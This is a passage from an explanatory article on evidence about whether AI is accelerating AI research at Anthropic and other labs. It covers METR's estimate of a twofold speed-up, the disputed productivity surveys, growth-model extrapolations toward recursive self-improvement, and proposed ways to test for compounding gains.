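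People still directed the research at Anthropic. Employees told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The simple version of the growth model, in which AI does all the research, therefore didn't describe Anthropic in October 2026.

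### Redactions and replies

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The removed evidence isn't decisive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

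McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The sale gives it an interest in appearing to make fast progress, although METR reached its estimate independently.

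In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation would put fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also includes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, based on Anthropic's records of who leads its research. In Todd's extrapolation, Claude leads that research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. There is much less evidence of progress on some of these tasks, including choosing research directions and judging ambiguous results.

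The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, the product of A and T, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predictions, was 8 percent. A factor of 1.9 at one company is well short of a tripling, but it came three years before 2029.

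### The companies' own measures

AI companies' own figures generally look more dramatic than METR's. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026) finds that if the code is as good and as concise as before, an eightfold increase in code more than doubles a researcher's output in every standard economic model he tried. For example, if code and other work contribute equally, so that quadrupling either one doubles the output, eight times the code yields about 2.8 times the research. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. AI tends to write longer code than people do, so the starting figure of eight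 is too high.

Surveys of staff give even larger numbers. In informal polls in October 2026, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a speedup for individuals doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey, citing the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed.

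In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a sceptic proposes a stricter reading of such claims. A fourfold gain should mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if all its technical staff got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. He considers a gain of that size very unlikely for the models of the time.

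If research effort had risen twelvefold while progress only doubled, λ would be about 0.28, since 12^0.28 is about 2. Most of the extra effort would have been wasted, perhaps because staff were waiting for experiments. More likely, the polls greatly exaggerate the gain. Either way, they can't be used to measure how fast the models improve.

Other measures test AI systems directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic asks each new model to make the same piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement at a task whose results a computer can check. But it doesn't mean Anthropic trains models 52 times faster, since its engineers had presumably already optimised the code they use to train models. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody has audited these figures.

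Models have gained less on Anthropic's measure of judgement. Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. In the summer experiment on unpublished papers, agents also managed little beyond the engineering. Progress on tasks that a computer can check may therefore be well ahead of progress on the rest of research.

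In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI had become much more valuable to its researchers. But the figure measures an input to research, and the share could still be small if it started near zero. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

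Anthropic was more cautious about its overall research speed. In August 2026 it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was also less confident than before, because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. In September, according to Mowshowitz, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. These figures are compatible with METR's twofold acceleration, because that figure includes causes other than AI.

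METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already passed the level of research acceleration that Anthropic treats as an early warning.

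### Telling a one-time speed-up from compounding

A company can speed up considerably without compounding. Suppose AI assistance doubles its research effort once, and effort otherwise grows as before. In the growth model, the pace of progress jumps and then gradually falls back to its old rate, because the company reaches harder problems sooner. With returns of 1, its software ends up twice as efficient as it would have been. If efficiency triples every year, the company ends up about seven and a half months ahead, and the lead never grows beyond that.

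Cunningham and colleagues describe two other ways progress can speed up and then stall, which they call "growth spurts". AI may improve only part of the work, and the rest then limits overall progress. A process may also be close to its limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can at most double in speed. Spurts are most likely in tasks that are easy to check, where AI helps most.

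New methods invented by people can also speed up progress in a way that looks like feedback. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the ECI, found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI ability. Much of the change appeared to come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Their performance jumped once, then improved two to three times as fast as that of other models. But several curves fit each measure well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate from the data.

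In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for a jump in ability in early 2026. One was that Anthropic had trained a much larger model, which brought progress forward in a way it couldn't keep repeating. He noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Another was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun. He thought the loop less plausible at the time, but couldn't rule it out.

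Compounding differs from all of these because the pace has to keep rising. If AI did all the research and λ − β were 0.5, the growth rate of A would double each time A quadrupled, a gain of about nine ECI points. On a chart of scores over time, the line would keep getting steeper. After a one-time speed-up, the line would bend upwards once, then stay straight or slowly return to its old slope. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average pace in two periods, so it can't distinguish these shapes. Scores from further model generations could, as long as the benchmarks still have room for higher scores.

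Even an upward curve would not be enough to show that improvements compound, because companies keep adding inputs. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and researchers. This feedback loop can run only as fast as companies can raise money and build data centres, and it doesn't require AI to be any good at research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion that excludes this effect. A system produces a recursive gain if its successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a series of systems.

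One could test whether improvements compound by giving several generations of models the same chips, budget and training recipe, and asking each to improve the recipe. To show whether progress continues after the easy gains are gone, later models should also start from the recipe the previous one produced. Improvements compound, at least for that kind of recipe, if each generation needs less computing power than the last to achieve the next doubling of efficiency, but not if each needs more, even if the later models are much better researchers.

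Measuring the effect inside a company requires different data. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. To measure e directly, a company could randomly assign some teams a newer model and others an older one. To find out whether experiments are the bottleneck, it could randomly give teams more researchers or more computing power. That would be expensive, so they suggest instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

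Anthropic already has some of these data. METR saw the company's records of algorithmic efficiency, staffing and spending on AI agents over time, and someone with the same access could estimate the returns to research much better than anyone can from public data.
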